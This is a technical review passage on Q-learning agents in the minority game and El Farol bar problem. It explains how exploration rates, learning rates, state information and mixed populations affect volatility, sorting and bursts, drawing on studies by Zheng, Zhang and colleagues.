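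A higher temperature weakens the habits that sustain cycles. At τ = 0.012, an agent with a gap of 0.009 between its values picks the lower-valued action about a third of the time. Agents that never win in a cycle also start to pick the lower-valued action sometimes, while the gap between their values is still much larger. These departures from habit can break even a cycle in which every agent wins. Zheng and colleagues found that cycles of seven or eight rounds were common at τ = 0.00001, rarer at 0.00004 and almost absent at 0.008. The share of runs that reached the optimum rose from about 30 per cent to 100 per cent at τ = 0.012. With 100 runs at each temperature, a success rate of 100 per cent is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3 per cent.

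Zheng and colleagues compare the cycles to local minima and the optimum to a global minimum, which the agents reach because exploration moves them out of the local minima. They have no analytical theory for this comparison but suggest energy landscape theory as a starting point. The minority game has a potential when each agent has a single state, but nobody has identified a quantity that these agents minimise when each has a table of 102 states. The thresholds of 0.012 and 0.24 are therefore measurements for one set of parameters, and no formula yet predicts how they would change with other parameters.

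### Fifty goers, fifty stayers and one loser

In the efficient range, attendance is always 50 or 51, so the agents use only two rows of their tables. In each of these rows, 50 agents are committed to going, 50 are committed to staying at home, and one chooses at random. Whichever side the last agent joins becomes the larger one, with 51 agents, so that agent gets nothing and the 50 on the other side win.

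Zheng and colleagues call this agent the "pathetic individual". Its preferences happened to be the weakest early in the run. Its constant losses keep both its values close to zero, so it continues to choose each side half the time.

The other 100 agents stay committed because the loser chooses at random. Each of them wins in half of all rounds, and the value of its preferred action settles at around 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5. Even ten losses in a row lower this value by less than 10 per cent. If the loser always went to the bar, the other 50 agents there would lose every round too, and their preference for it would slowly fade.

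Sometimes two agents compete before one of them becomes the final loser. In one run, agent 39 was the undecided agent after an attendance of 50, and agent 71 was the undecided agent after an attendance of 51. Each was committed in the state where the other was undecided, so each sometimes won because of the other's choice. Agent 39 happened to win more often, and its values rose faster, until it became committed to going after an attendance of 50 as well. Agent 71 was already committed to going in that state, so there were now 51 committed goers, and all of them lost. Agent 71 had earned the least and had the weakest preference, so it began to waver and eventually became the loser in both states.

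By the end of this run, agent 39 had committed to going after an attendance of 50 and staying at home after an attendance of 51. It therefore neither always goes nor always stays at home, and over the whole run it goes about half the time. Zheng and colleagues say that their results confirm Whitehead's theorem, in which some agents always go and the rest never do. In this run, at least, that split holds only within each state. The group is just as efficient, because the agents still divide evenly in each row of the tables.

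They also conclude that these differences among the agents' learned policies make optimal coordination possible. That is true of this crowd. The differences may not be necessary in general, because Zheng and colleagues' 2026 review describes a different learning rule that keeps volatility low without sorting.

### How the gains are shared

If all 101 agents flip coins, each wins about 46 per cent of the time. At the optimum, 100 of them win 50 per cent of the time and one never wins. Compared with coin flipping, the loser's win rate falls by more than eleven times as much as each other agent's rises. If the agents took turns being the loser, the bar would be just as well used, and each agent would win about 49.5 per cent of the time, half a percentage point less than the 100 winners.

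The optimum is still much fairer than a permanently fixed split, in which the same 50 agents always win and 51 never do. It is less fair than the kind of lasting cycle that traps agents that explore little, in which the bar is poorly used but every agent wins at least once.

The loser can't escape by changing sides, because it always loses there too. It could escape by going to the bar every week. The other 50 goers would lose along with it until one of them began to waver, and from then on the stubborn agent would win half the time. A Q-learner cannot deliberately do this, because each loss weakens its preference for going unless the value it gives to going is already high. A more strategic agent could, and its losses would shift to another agent.

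### Mistakes and the upper limit on exploration

Softmax agents occasionally choose the lower-valued action, however strong their preferences are. Suppose a committed goer stays at home by mistake. If the undecided agent goes that week, attendance is 50, the undecided agent wins for once, and the crowd continues as before. If the undecided agent also stays at home, attendance is 49, and the agents must then use a different row of their tables, in which they may not have sorted.

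This rarely destroys the pattern, because the agents' tables keep their preferences for states 50 and 51 while attendance is at other values. Even if every agent chose by coin flip in the other states, attendance would return to 50 or 51 after about six rounds on average, and the committed agents would then resume their old choices. The excursion changes only one of the entries for 50 and 51 in each table. A preferred action worth 5 falls to 4.5 at worst, still far above the value of the alternative.

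Mistakes remain occasional only at low temperatures. For illustration, suppose that a committed agent values its preferred action at 5 and the other at 1, a gap of 4. At τ = 0.1, the 100 committed agents would together make about one mistake every 2 × 10¹⁵ rounds. At τ = 0.24 they would make one about every 170,000 rounds, and at τ = 0.26 one about every 48,000. Each simulation lasted 55,000 rounds, so if the actual gaps are about this size, longer runs would show breakdowns at temperatures somewhat below 0.24.

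A mistake also makes the next one more likely. The agent wins nothing from the mistake, but if the next attendance is 50 or 51, the update credits the mistaken action with a tenth of that state's discounted value. The action's value rises from 1 to 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 5 = 1.35. At τ = 0.26, this increase makes the agent nearly four times as likely to repeat the mistake.

An agent that kept trying the other action would eventually value it at about 4.5, because by departing once it loses only the half point it would have won on average that week, and its prospects afterwards are much the same. A gap of 0.5 between the values of the two actions would be too small to keep attendance steady, since at τ = 0.1 the 100 committed agents would make about two mistakes every three rounds. The optimum is therefore stable partly because the agents stopped exploring before they learned how little they lose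 by departing.

At τ = 0.26, just above the efficient range, Zheng and colleagues saw the pattern form and then collapse. After about 1,000 rounds, the crowd had sorted into 50 goers, 50 stayers and one undecided agent. Later, some committed agents acted against their preferences, which changed the other agents' rewards and weakened their preferences. The undecided agent could also develop a preference for one side. More agents then acted against their preferences, until the two groups dissolved.

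### Why too much exploration can be worse than coin-flipping

At τ = 0.5, the crowd never sorts fully. In any state, most agents have a weak preference, but some have a strong one. Zheng and colleagues counted a preference as strong if the agent chose one action more than 95 per cent of the time, and as weak if it chose each action between 35 and 65 per cent of the time. Strong preferences lasted about a hundred times as long as agents with weak preferences took to change their action.

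The numbers committed to each side are usually unequal, and this imbalance persists while the other agents keep switching. Suppose 20 agents are committed to going, 10 to staying at home, and 71 flip coins. Average attendance is then 55.5, five above capacity. The coin-flippers contribute a variance of 17.75 and the imbalance adds 5² = 25, which gives a volatility of 42.75/101, or 0.42. Zheng and colleagues attribute the poor results at this temperature to such slowly changing imbalances.

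The imbalances cannot fully explain the volatility. With 15 agents committed to each side, the same calculation gives only 0.18, because the committed agents add no variance. If each committed agent had independently come to prefer one side or the other with equal probability, the balanced and unbalanced cases would average exactly 0.25 over many runs. By the variance identity, independent agents who are equally likely to be on either side contribute ¼ each, however often they switch. A volatility above 0.25 requires a positive correlation between the agents' choices, so the committed agents must have tended to favour the same side, or the others must have tended to move together.

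A likely cause is that all agents learn from the same results. If only 40 agents go to the bar after an attendance of 47, all 40 raise the value they assign to going after that attendance, and more agents are likely to go the next time it occurs. Zheng and colleagues distinguish their result from the herding in the original minority game, where many agents follow the same fixed table. The agents here have separate tables, but shared experience can still make those tables similar.

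As the temperature rises further, differences between the agents' values affect their choices less. Above about τ = 5, strong preferences and the correlations both disappear, and volatility returns to 0.25. Moderately excessive exploration can thus be more harmful than complete randomness, because agents at τ = 0.5 still respond to their experience strongly enough to crowd the same side, but not reliably enough to stay sorted.

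### Learning rate and discount factor

Zheng and colleagues also varied α and γ while keeping the temperature at 0.1. Volatility was near its minimum when α was small and γ was large, which made agents weigh both long experience and future rewards. It exceeded 0.25 when α was large and γ was small, and was intermediate for other combinations.

The worst results in this range occur at α = 1 and γ = 0, where the value of an action is its last result, 1 or 0. An agent that has just won in a state almost always repeats its choice there. An agent that loses has two values of zero, because it lost the last time it took the other action or has never taken it. It therefore chooses at random the next time, switching with probability one half. This is the lose-and-switch rule with p = 0.5, for which Reents and colleagues' formula gives a volatility of 3.0. A small learning rate prevents such swings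 because no single result can reverse an established preference.

The effect of γ is harder to interpret because raising γ makes an agent explore less as well as look further ahead. The softmax rule depends on the gap between the values of the actions, divided by the temperature, and this gap grows with γ. A committed agent that wins half the time values its preferred action at about 0.5 when γ = 0 and at about 5 when γ = 0.9. At γ = 0 the gap is only about 0.5, and in a crowd that had sorted, about two agents would again depart every three rounds, enough to lift the volatility to about 0.009. Zheng and colleagues attribute the benefit of a large γ to better guidance from the future, but reduced exploration could produce at least part of it. Separating the two effects would require lowering the temperature along with γ, so that the chance of departing from an established preference stayed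 the same.

The runs for this comparison were also much shorter than the others, with 8,000 rounds to settle and 2,000 to measure. Agents with a very small α change their values slowly, so some crowds that Zheng and colleagues classed as only partly coordinated might have reached the optimum in a longer run.

### Larger crowds, other capacities and even numbers

Zheng and colleagues also simulated crowds of up to 1,001 agents and found almost the same temperature ranges as with 101. The agents sort at temperatures up to about 0.24 for both 101 and 1,001 agents. In the theory of agents with a single state, however, a crowd that starts from coin-flipping sorts only if τ is below 0.04 for 101 agents and below about 0.013 for 1,001.

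The starting values probably explain much of the difference. All values start at zero and rewards are never negative, so in the early rounds an action tends to gain value whenever an agent takes it. If an agent happens to go to the bar more often than it stays at home in some state, its value for going grows faster, even if both actions win equally often. The softmax rule then makes the agent go even more often. This feedback resembles the one in Whitehead's urns. It does not weaken as the crowd grows, because it doesn't depend on agents affecting each other's rewards.

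If this explanation is right, the results depend on the agents' initial expectations. If all values started at 10, the highest possible, most payoffs would fall below what the agents expected. The action an agent chose more often would lose value faster, and the agent would shift towards the one it had neglected. Agents might still sort later through the weaker feedback from one another's choices, but that requires a lower temperature. Zheng and colleagues report results only for tables that start at zero.

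They also changed the capacity while keeping 101 agents, and again found that moderate exploration worked best. Coin-flipping has a volatility above 0.25 when the capacity is changed, as it does in Arthur's bar.

An even number of agents can split exactly in half, so the game needs a rule for ties. Zheng and colleagues simulated 100 agents with a capacity of 50 and let the bar-goers win ties. The agents ended up as 50 committed goers, 49 committed stayers and one agent that always lost, and attendance again moved randomly between 50 and 51. A permanent 50/50 split would use the bar slightly better, with a volatility of zero and 50 winners every week, compared with a volatility of about 0.005 and an average of 49.5 winners for the learned pattern. But in a permanent split, the same 50 agents would stay at home and lose every week, and their preferences would fade. The learners settle where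 both groups win often enough to stay committed, which need not be where volatility is lowest.

### How much the agents need to know

Every agent in these simulations knows exactly how many people went to the bar the week before. An agent that miscounted by one person would use the wrong row of its table. Confusing 50 with 51 would not affect an agent that goes after either number, but an agent like number 39, which goes after 50 and stays at home after 51, would regularly make the wrong choice. *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design* (Polenakis, Kastampolidou and Andronikos, 2026) proposes a version of the game in which each visitor sees only some of the others at the bar, so agents have different information about the same evening.

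Another difficulty is that the table grows with the crowd. It has 204 entries for 101 agents and 2,004 for 1,001, and the agent has to learn each row separately. In practice the agent uses far fewer rows. While agents still choose almost at random, attendance in a crowd of 101 nearly always lies between 35 and 66, and once they have sorted, only two rows matter. The number of rows in regular use during the early rounds grows roughly with the square root of the population, so it is about three times as large for 1,001 agents as for 101.

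Agents can sort themselves using much coarser information. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Reinforcement Learning Synergy in Resource Allocation*, gave Q-learners only the winning side in each of the last three rounds, so there were eight states regardless of the population's size. There were 301 agents, with the same learning rate and discount factor as before, but with a reward of −1 for losing and the ε-greedy rule with ε = 0.01. When all the agents were Q-learners, volatility was lower than with coin-flippers. When 15 per cent of the population used the original minority game's fixed strategies instead, the Q-learners formed two groups of equal size that almost always made opposite choices, and a third group that did not settle.

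The ε-greedy agents never stop trying the other action, so they keep learning how much they lose by switching. Sorting can still survive, because under their rule even a small gap between the values can maintain a preference. However, with ε = 0.01, independent random picks alone would keep the volatility of a fully sorted crowd at about 0.005 or more.

Agents may still need some information about the crowd. In *Artificial intelligence meets minority game* (2018), Q-learners approached the optimum from any starting point, but large fluctuations repeatedly interrupted their progress. In their review, Zheng and colleagues attribute such fluctuations to the agents' state, which included each agent's own last choice but not the others'.

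## Simulations in which agents see only their own last choice

An agent whose state is its own last choice has a table of only four entries, however large the crowd is. Two entries hold the values of going to the bar and of staying home after a week when the agent went, and the other two hold the values of the same choices after a week when it stayed home.

Physicists applied Q-learning to the minority game long before the simulations with attendance as the state. Andrecut, Ali and Ali (2001) reported in *Q learning in the minority game* that Q-learning suppressed the crowding typical of the original game's fixed strategies, and that the agents settled close to the best Nash equilibrium. In *Reinforcement learning meets minority game* (the published version of *Artificial intelligence meets minority game*), Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2019) gave four-entry tables to many more agents and examined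 why large fluctuations kept interrupting their progress towards the optimum.

### Stayers and switchers

The simulation had 5,001 agents and a capacity of 2,500.5. The learning rate and the discount factor were both 0.9. The agents followed the ε-greedy rule with ε = 0.02, so each took its lower-valued action in about 1 per cent of rounds. All entries in the agents' tables started at zero.

Attendance soon began to swing from one side of capacity to the other in alternate rounds, and two types of agent emerged. Stayers kept to one side, either the bar or home, and won every other round. Switchers changed sides every round and won every time, for as long as the oscillation lasted. (A stayer here is any agent that repeats its choice, not only one that stays at home.)

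The update rule gives the values at which their tables settle. A stayer revises the same entry each round, and that entry is also the best one in its next state. With α = γ = 0.9, a win changes its value from Q to

0.1 × Q + 0.9 × (1 + 0.9 × Q) = 0.91Q + 0.9

and a loss changes it to 0.91Q. If wins and losses alternate, the value moves between a high point H and a low point L, where H = 0.91L + 0.9 and L = 0.91H. The solution is H = 0.9/(1 − 0.91²) = 5.24 and L = 4.76. A switcher wins every round, so its value satisfies Q = 0.91Q + 0.9, which gives 10, the highest value possible.

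The switchers win every time because this model gives rewards one round late, as the same group pointed out in a later paper. An agent scores a point if it chooses the side that was less crowded in the previous round. The switchers therefore score by moving to that side, although their arrival makes it the crowded side in the current round and so causes the oscillation. As a result, the agents with the highest values in their tables are always in the crowd.

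### How exploration shrinks the oscillation

Suppose a switcher is at the bar with most of the other switchers. Its two values for switching are 10 and its values for staying are zero. It explores by staying at the bar for one more round. It earns nothing, but its next state is worth 10, so the value of staying at the bar rises to 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.1.

The agent is now out of step with the other switchers. Each time it changes sides, it moves to the side that was crowded in the previous round and earns nothing. After four such moves, its values for switching have fallen to about 7.7 and 7.4, below its value of 8.1 for staying at the bar. It then stays there and earns a point.

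Zhang and colleagues estimate that a switcher becomes a stayer with a probability of about ε/2 per round, and a stayer becomes a switcher with a probability of only about ε/16. A stayer that explores becomes a switcher only if it explores at the right moment and its other values also favour switching. At ε = 0.02, about 1 per cent of the switchers become stayers each round, which would halve the number of switchers in about 70 rounds. The oscillation gets smaller as that number falls.

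The estimate does not show that the oscillation disappears, because if both rates stayed constant, the two flows would balance with one agent in nine still switching. With 5,001 agents, that is about 556 switchers, who could move attendance about 280 above and below capacity if they all switched together.

When Zhang and colleagues set ε to zero during a run, the oscillation continued but stopped shrinking. Without random choices, no switcher falls out of step, so the numbers of switchers and stayers remain fixed. The agents repeat an inefficient pattern because none of them tries anything else, as in the cycles among softmax agents at very low temperatures.

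### Bursts

The oscillation shrinks until the same side wins twice in a row. Attendance then starts to swing widely again, and the process begins anew.

A second consecutive loss lowers a stayer's value for staying from 4.76 to 4.34. If its value for changing sides lies between these two numbers, the agent switches. All the stayers on the losing side have had the same recent results and hold similar values, so many of them can switch in the same round. Zhang and colleagues describe the result as more switchers and fewer stayers, which restores the large oscillation.

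The same side can win twice in a row for two reasons. The first is an imbalance between the agents who stay at the bar and those who stay at home. If 200 more agents stay at the bar than at home, attendance oscillates around a midpoint 100 above capacity. It still falls below capacity every other round while there are more than 200 switchers, but stays above capacity once there are fewer. The second reason is chance. When the oscillation is down to a few agents, random choices can keep attendance on the same side of capacity for a second round. Zhang and colleagues put this random variation at about √(εN), or 10 agents, and a direct calculation from the 1 per cent departure rate gives about seven.

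The crowd is therefore most easily destabilized when it is closest to the optimum. Zhang and colleagues call exploration a "double-edged sword" because it shrinks the oscillation but also helps trigger the bursts. Random variation matters less in larger crowds, where it is a smaller share of the population. In an infinitely large crowd with equal numbers of stayers on the two sides, the oscillation would shrink towards the optimum without bursts.

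Zhang and colleagues also counted the rounds between bursts in one long run. Odd intervals were rarer than even ones, and the most common odd interval was shorter than the most common even one. Because the winning side alternates, an interval is even if it starts and ends on the same side of capacity, and odd if it starts on one side and ends on the other. This explains why there are two kinds of interval, but not why odd ones were rarer or shorter. Intervals also tended to be longer when the midpoint of the oscillation was closer to capacity, as expected if imbalances among stayers cause many of the bursts.

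A simplified model in which all agents share a single table produces the same shrinking oscillations and bursts. Its bursts are larger than in the simulation and come at almost constant intervals, because all the agents react at once. Differences among the agents' tables thus seem to make the bursts smaller without preventing them.

Zhang and colleagues do not report a volatility for these runs. Even rare bursts could make it high, because volatility squares the distance from capacity. A round in which attendance is 500 away from capacity contributes 500²/5,001, or about 50. One such round in every 200 would raise the average to the coin-flip benchmark of 0.25, even if attendance matched capacity in all the others.

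### Immediate rewards

In *Self organizing optimization and phase transition in reinforcement learning minority game system* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), agents have the same four-entry tables but receive their reward for the current round, and the bursts disappear. At low ε, attendance oscillates gently and irregularly around capacity, and stayers again come to outnumber switchers.

Most of the detailed results are for 10,000 agents with α = 0.3 and γ = 0.9.

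| Exploration rate ε | What the crowd does |
|---|---|
| Very low | Oscillates irregularly, with less variation than under coin-flipping |
| Rising to about 0.235 | Oscillates irregularly, with rapidly growing swings |
| Above about 0.235 | Alternates regularly between a high and a low attendance; the swings first grow with ε, then shrink |
| Close to 1 | Looks like coin-flipping |

As Zheng and colleagues found for softmax agents who know the attendance, a moderate excess of exploration gives worse results than coin-flipping.

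The change at 0.235 is abrupt. Physicists call it a first-order phase transition, like the boiling of water, because two kinds of behaviour are possible at the same point. Close to the threshold, the crowd stays in one pattern for a long time and then jumps to the other. The average time between jumps grows exponentially with the number of agents. When Zhang and colleagues slowly raised and then lowered ε, the size of the fluctuations followed a different curve in each direction. A large crowd's behaviour near the threshold can therefore depend on whether its agents previously explored more or less, as in the small games that Leonardos and Piliouras studied.

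The threshold falls as α rises, but γ has no consistent effect on it. The share of agents taking part in the swings hardly depends on the crowd size N, so volatility grows in proportion to N, as it does when losers switch with a fixed probability. The regular alternation persists even at ε = 0.76, when agents pick at random in about three rounds out of four, with attendance in a crowd of 10,000 still clustering around two values.

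Zhang and colleagues attribute the large swings to a competition between pursuing reward and exploring at random, but they do not explain how exploration strengthens the swings. Perhaps agents who explore often keep trying both actions, so the two values in each row stay close together. Under the ε-greedy rule, even a tiny gap decides the choice, so a single loss can reverse that choice. Many losers would then change sides at once, much as they do under lose-and-switch.

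At very low ε, the outcome depends on the tables' initial values. Zhang and colleagues compared tables that initially favoured staying, tables that initially favoured switching, and random ones, and found a different best exploration rate for each. The share of agents who started at the bar affected the size of the fluctuations but not the best rate.

### Does ignorance of the crowd cause the fluctuations?

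Zheng and colleagues suggest that the fluctuations might arise because agents consider only their own actions. The simulations with immediate rewards cast doubt on this as an explanation of the bursts. Agents in those simulations knew no more about the crowd, yet their attendance showed no bursts, even when α and γ were both 0.9, as in 2019. The comparison is imperfect because the later simulations had twice as many agents and started with random tables, but the delay in rewards is the more likely cause of the bursts.

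The agents' limited information could still explain why the later crowds fluctuated irregularly instead of settling at the optimum, but the models differ in too many other ways to tell.

| | Zheng and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | Zhang and colleagues, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | Last attendance | Own last choice | Own last choice |
| Agents | 101 in most runs | 5,001 | 10,000 in most runs |
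| Learning rate α | 0.1 in most runs | 0.9 | 0.3 in most detailed runs |
| Choice rule | Softmax | ε-greedy | ε-greedy |
| Reward | Immediate | One round late | Immediate |
| Starting values | Zero | Zero | Random |
| Best behaviour | Steady optimum | Approach to the optimum, then bursts | Gentle, irregular oscillation |

The learning rate alone could make a large difference. At α = 0.9, each loss lowers a stayer's value by 9 per cent, compared with 1 per cent at α = 0.1. Trying the other side once at α = 0.9 also replaces nine tenths of its old value, so one lucky result can make it look better than the agent's usual choice. The choice rule matters too, because only softmax agents explore less as their preferences strengthen.

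Agents can stay at the optimum without knowing the attendance, because a four-entry table is enough for an agent that always goes, never goes or chooses at random. Information about the crowd might still help them reach it. One could test this by running the same crowd twice with the same learning rate, choice rule and rewards, changing only the state.

### The noise floor

Even in a perfectly sorted crowd, constant ε-greedy exploration keeps volatility above a floor. If agents depart from their preferences independently, each contributes a variance of (ε/2) × (1 − ε/2), so the volatility is

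0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099

at ε = 0.02. This is about a twenty-fifth of the coin-flip benchmark. It does not depend on the number of agents, whereas the best possible volatility falls as the crowd grows. For 101 agents the floor is four times the minimum, and for 5,001 it is about 200 times the minimum. In absolute terms the loss is still small, since attendance among the 5,001 would typically be only seven away from capacity. The bursts are far larger than that, so the noise floor cannot account for them.

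A schedule that gradually reduces ε would lower the floor almost in proportion. If ε falls too quickly, however, exploration ends while many switchers remain. In the 2019 model, if only conversions of switchers into stayers are counted, starting ε at 0.02 and halving it every 100 rounds leaves nearly a quarter of the switchers unconverted, and the oscillation they cause continues indefinitely. Under the same assumption, if ε equals 2/t from round 100 onwards, where t is the round number, it also starts at 0.02, but by round 10,000 only 1 per cent of the original switchers remain and the floor has fallen to 0.0001.

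Even the slower schedule would not prevent the bursts caused by unequal numbers of stayers, because those bursts do not depend on random picks. With immediate rewards, the final result could depend on the starting tables. Zhang and colleagues compare their crowds at low ε to a glass, a material that cooled so fast that its molecules got stuck in a disordered arrangement.

A falling schedule also assumes that conditions stay the same. If the capacity of the bar changes after the agents have stopped exploring, they may be slow to find out. Noda (2014), in *Robustness of Optimality of Exploration Ratio against Agent Population in Multiagent Learning*, analysed this problem for ε-greedy agents who choose among K options and revise their estimates after every T rounds. The average squared error in what they learn is at least

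T·v + K·g/(εT) + εN·(2 − (K + 1)ε/K)

where v is the amount by which conditions drift per round and g measures how hard it is to learn from the payoffs. The first term is the error from outdated observations. The second grows when agents explore too little, and the third is the noise from everybody else's exploration.

The best ε does not depend on the number of agents if, as Noda found under several simplifying assumptions, g grows in proportion to N. A larger crowd then increases the harm from too little exploration and from too much by the same factor, although the third term alone suggests that agents in large crowds should explore less. In simulations with 100 to 1,000 agents, three options and a slowly drifting capacity, the error was lowest at an ε of about 0.02, 0.03 or 0.05, depending on how payoffs fell with crowding. Those payoffs fell gradually, whereas in the minority game one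 extra person can turn a win into a loss, so the best rates may differ there. In a minority-game crowd that had otherwise settled perfectly, exploring at these rates would keep volatility at about 0.01 to 0.024.

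## Simulations of mixed and uniform populations

In the simulations of Zheng and colleagues, 101 identical agents used the bar well only after they had acquired different preferences. Other crowds might differ from the start, or perhaps not need to differ at all. A short calculation settles part of this question. Suppose that N agents have the same information, that each goes to the bar with the same probability p, and that they choose independently. With a capacity of N/2, the expected squared distance between attendance and capacity, divided by N, is

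¼ + (N − 1)(p − ½)²

This is lowest at p = ½, where it equals the coin-flip benchmark of 0.25. With 101 agents, it rises to 1.25 at p = 0.6. Using a different p after each attendance would not help, because the formula holds in every round. Identical agents with identical information therefore never do better than coin-flipping. To beat the benchmark, some agents must be more likely to go than others in the same round.

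Lose-and-switch agents meet this condition although they all follow the same rule, because their last choices differ and each agent knows its own. Agents that share the same information must differ in some other way. A designer can give them different strategies, learning rules or exploration rates. Identical learners can also acquire opposite preferences by chance, as they do when they sort.

### Fixed strategies

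In the original minority game of Challet and Zhang, each agent starts with a few built-in strategies, usually two, drawn at random. A strategy specifies whether to go or stay at home for every possible history of results over the last m rounds. With m = 3 there are eight histories and therefore 2⁸ = 256 possible strategies. After every round, the agent gives a point to each of its strategies that would have picked the winning side, whether or not it used that strategy. In the next round it follows the strategy with the most points.

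Saw and Chew (2019), in *No-boarding buses*, simulated this game with two strategies per agent, averaging over 100 runs of 20,000 rounds each. Like Chakraborti and colleagues, they found herding at low ratios of histories to agents, 2^m/N, and a return towards coin-flipping at high ones. Volatility was lowest near a ratio of 0.34, a little below the earlier figure of about 0.4. With 101 agents, the whole-number value of m that comes closest to both figures is 5, which gives a ratio of 0.32.

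Near the minimum, about half the agents always use the same one of their two strategies. Physicists call these agents frozen. A frozen agent does not necessarily go every time, because its strategy can be to go after some histories and stay home after others.

### Crowds and opposing crowds

Every strategy has an opposite, which prescribes the other action after every history. Agents who follow the same strategy act as a crowd, and those who follow its opposite cancel some of that crowd's effect. Jefferies, Hart and colleagues (2000), in *Mixed population Minority Game with generalized strategies*, calculate the variance of attendance from the sizes of these groups:

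σ² = sum over pairs of opposite strategies of ¼ × (crowd − opposing crowd)²

A simplified calculation counts only 2^(m+1) strategies, where m is the number of past rounds agents remember. These strategies are chosen so that any two are either opposites or agree on exactly half the histories. With a memory of two rounds, there are eight strategies, or four opposite pairs. Suppose that 101 agents each draw two of the eight at random and follow the one with more points. An agent follows the top-ranked strategy if it drew that strategy at least once. The probability is 15/64, so about 24 agents do. The opposite strategy is ranked last, and an agent follows it only if it drew it twice. The probability is 1/64, so one or two agents do. After opposing choices cancel, this pair leaves a net crowd of about 22 agents, and the other three pairs leave net crowds of about 16, 9 and 3. The formula gives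 a variance of 209 and a volatility of 2.1, eight times the benchmark.

For longer memories, the same calculation gives a volatility of about N/(12 × 2^m). Each extra round of memory halves the volatility because the agents spread over more strategies and the leading crowd shrinks. Near a ratio of 0.34, crowds and opposing crowds are small and similar enough in size to cancel much of each other's effect. With many more strategies, hardly any two agents follow the same strategy or opposite ones, and the population behaves as if each agent independently flipped a coin.

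Agents with short memories therefore still herd even though they hold different pairs of strategies. They all score their strategies on the same results, so everyone who holds a leading strategy uses it at the same time. Herding gets worse when each agent has more strategies. Saw and Chew note that the range of ratios in which agents beat coin-flipping then shrinks, probably because an agent with many strategies is more likely to hold one of the leaders. Herding also seems to require that the same agents meet every round. When Saw and Chew drew each round's players at random from a pool twice as large, herding at short memories disappeared.

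### Mixing short and long memories

If herding occurs because agents have the same kind of strategies, mixing kinds might reduce it. In *Enhanced winnings in a mixed-ability population playing a minority game*, Johnson, Hui and colleagues (1999) simulated a population of 101 agents, some of which remembered three rounds and the rest six. Each agent held seven strategies, enough for either type to herd on its own. Average winnings were highest with about 35 short-memory and 65 long-memory agents, exceeding those in a population of either type alone.

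The variance of a herd grows with the square of its size. If a herd splits into two equal halves that move independently, each half has a quarter of the original variance, and the total falls by half. Johnson and colleagues built a simple model that assumes this independence. It predicts the best result with 18 per cent short-memory agents. In the simulations, winnings peaked at about 35 per cent and were higher than the model predicted, so the two groups must have partly offset each other rather than moved independently.

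The long-memory agents also exploited patterns that the short-memory agents left in the results. With more than 45 short-memory agents present, the average long-memory agent won more than half of its rounds. No uniform population can achieve such an average, because the losers always outnumber the winners. With more than 60 short-memory agents, those agents earned as much as they would have without the long-memory agents. When Johnson and colleagues gave the agents random histories instead of the real ones, both the long-memory agents' profits and the peak in average winnings disappeared.

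The benefit depended on how badly the agents herded to begin with. When each agent had two strategies instead of seven, there was no discernible peak. The gain is also measured against two populations that did poorly. The model's best mixture yields 0.428 wins per agent per round, less than the 0.46 that coin-flippers get. The simulated agents did somewhat better than the model, but Johnson and colleagues do not report that the best mixture beat coin-flipping.

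### Unequal exploration among classical agents

Exploration is another way to break up a crowd. In the simulations of Jefferies and colleagues, a share q of the agents used the lower-scoring of their two strategies with probability θ, and the rest always used the better one. Each departure removes an agent from a popular strategy and may add one to the opposing crowd. Jefferies and colleagues derive the result

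σ = (1 − 2qθ) × σ₀

where σ₀ is the typical distance from the average when nobody explores. In the example above σ₀ is 14.5, compared with 5.0 for coin-flippers, so qθ must exceed about 0.33 before the crowd does better than coin-flipping. An agent that chooses between its strategies at random has θ = ½, the highest value that Jefferies and colleagues consider. At least 65 per cent of the agents must then explore. With fewer explorers the crowd stays worse than coin-flipping, however randomly they choose. Simulations with 101 agents and a memory of two rounds followed the formula closely over a wide range.

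The formula depends only on the product qθ, the population's average exploration rate. If 65 per cent of the agents choose between their strategies at random, volatility is the same as if every agent used its lower-scoring strategy 33 per cent of the time. In this theory, unequal exploration rates therefore have no advantage over a common rate with the same average.

The formula becomes unreliable when volatility is low. If every agent chooses between its strategies at random, the formula predicts zero volatility, because each crowd and its opposing crowd have the same average size. But in any single round, chance makes one of the two larger, so some volatility remains.

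### Classical agents beside Q-learners

In 2025, Zhang and colleagues simulated 301 ε-greedy Q-learners whose only information was which side had won each of the last three rounds. When all the agents were Q-learners, they did better than coin-flipping. In other runs, some of the 301 agents instead followed the classical rule, with two strategies each and the same information. For a purely classical population, the ratio is 8/301, or about 0.03, which is well within the herding range, and the approximation above gives a volatility of about 3.

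Volatility fell as classical agents were added to the Q-learners, although it might have been expected to rise. It kept falling until about 73 per cent of the population was classical (220 classical agents and 81 Q-learners), then jumped just above this share. Near the threshold, some runs had low volatility and others high, which is typical of a first-order transition.

To explain the improvement, Zhang and colleagues split the total volatility into the contributions of the two groups:

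volatility = f_c ψ_c + f_q ψ_q + 2r √(f_c ψ_c × f_q ψ_q)

Here f_c and f_q are the shares of classical agents and Q-learners. The volatilities ψ_c and ψ_q measure how much each group's attendance varies around its own average, and r is the correlation between the two groups' attendances. This is the variance identity applied to two groups instead of to individuals.

The two groups' fluctuations cancel completely if r = −1 and f_c ψ_c = f_q ψ_q, which requires the smaller group to vary more per agent. With 73 per cent classical agents, the Q-learners would need 2.7 times the volatility of the others. If ψ_c is 1 and ψ_q is 2.7, the total volatility is 1.46 when the groups move independently, but only 0.15 at a correlation of −0.9. The simulations fit this pattern, since the two groups had equal volatilities when they were the same size, and the total was lower than either.

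The behaviour of the classical agents suggests how the Q-learners offset them. Below the threshold, nearly every classical agent had settled on one of its two strategies, so the number of them at the bar was almost fixed for each of the eight histories. The Q-learners' tables had a row for each of these histories, so they could learn to fill the remaining places in each case. Above the threshold, the classical agents kept switching strategies, and the Q-learners no longer had a stable target. There were also fewer Q-learners to compensate, and even 81 of them acting together could shift attendance by only about 40 in either direction.

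### The agents that follow recent winners

When few classical agents were present, the Q-learners formed two opposed groups and a third that did not settle. Zhang and colleagues had set their clustering algorithm to form three groups, so the number of groups is not a finding. As the share of classical agents rose, the two opposed groups shrank and the third grew. Members of the third group increasingly made the same choices as each other, although they changed sides over time. Beyond the threshold, the algorithm no longer found distinct groups.

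When one side had won at least the last two rounds, agents in the third group chose that side. This is a momentum strategy, like that of investors who buy what has been rising and sell what has been falling. In the minority game, a side that keeps winning has too few agents, so these agents helped to fill it. Below the threshold, the same side won three rounds in a row less often than it would have if the agents had flipped coins.

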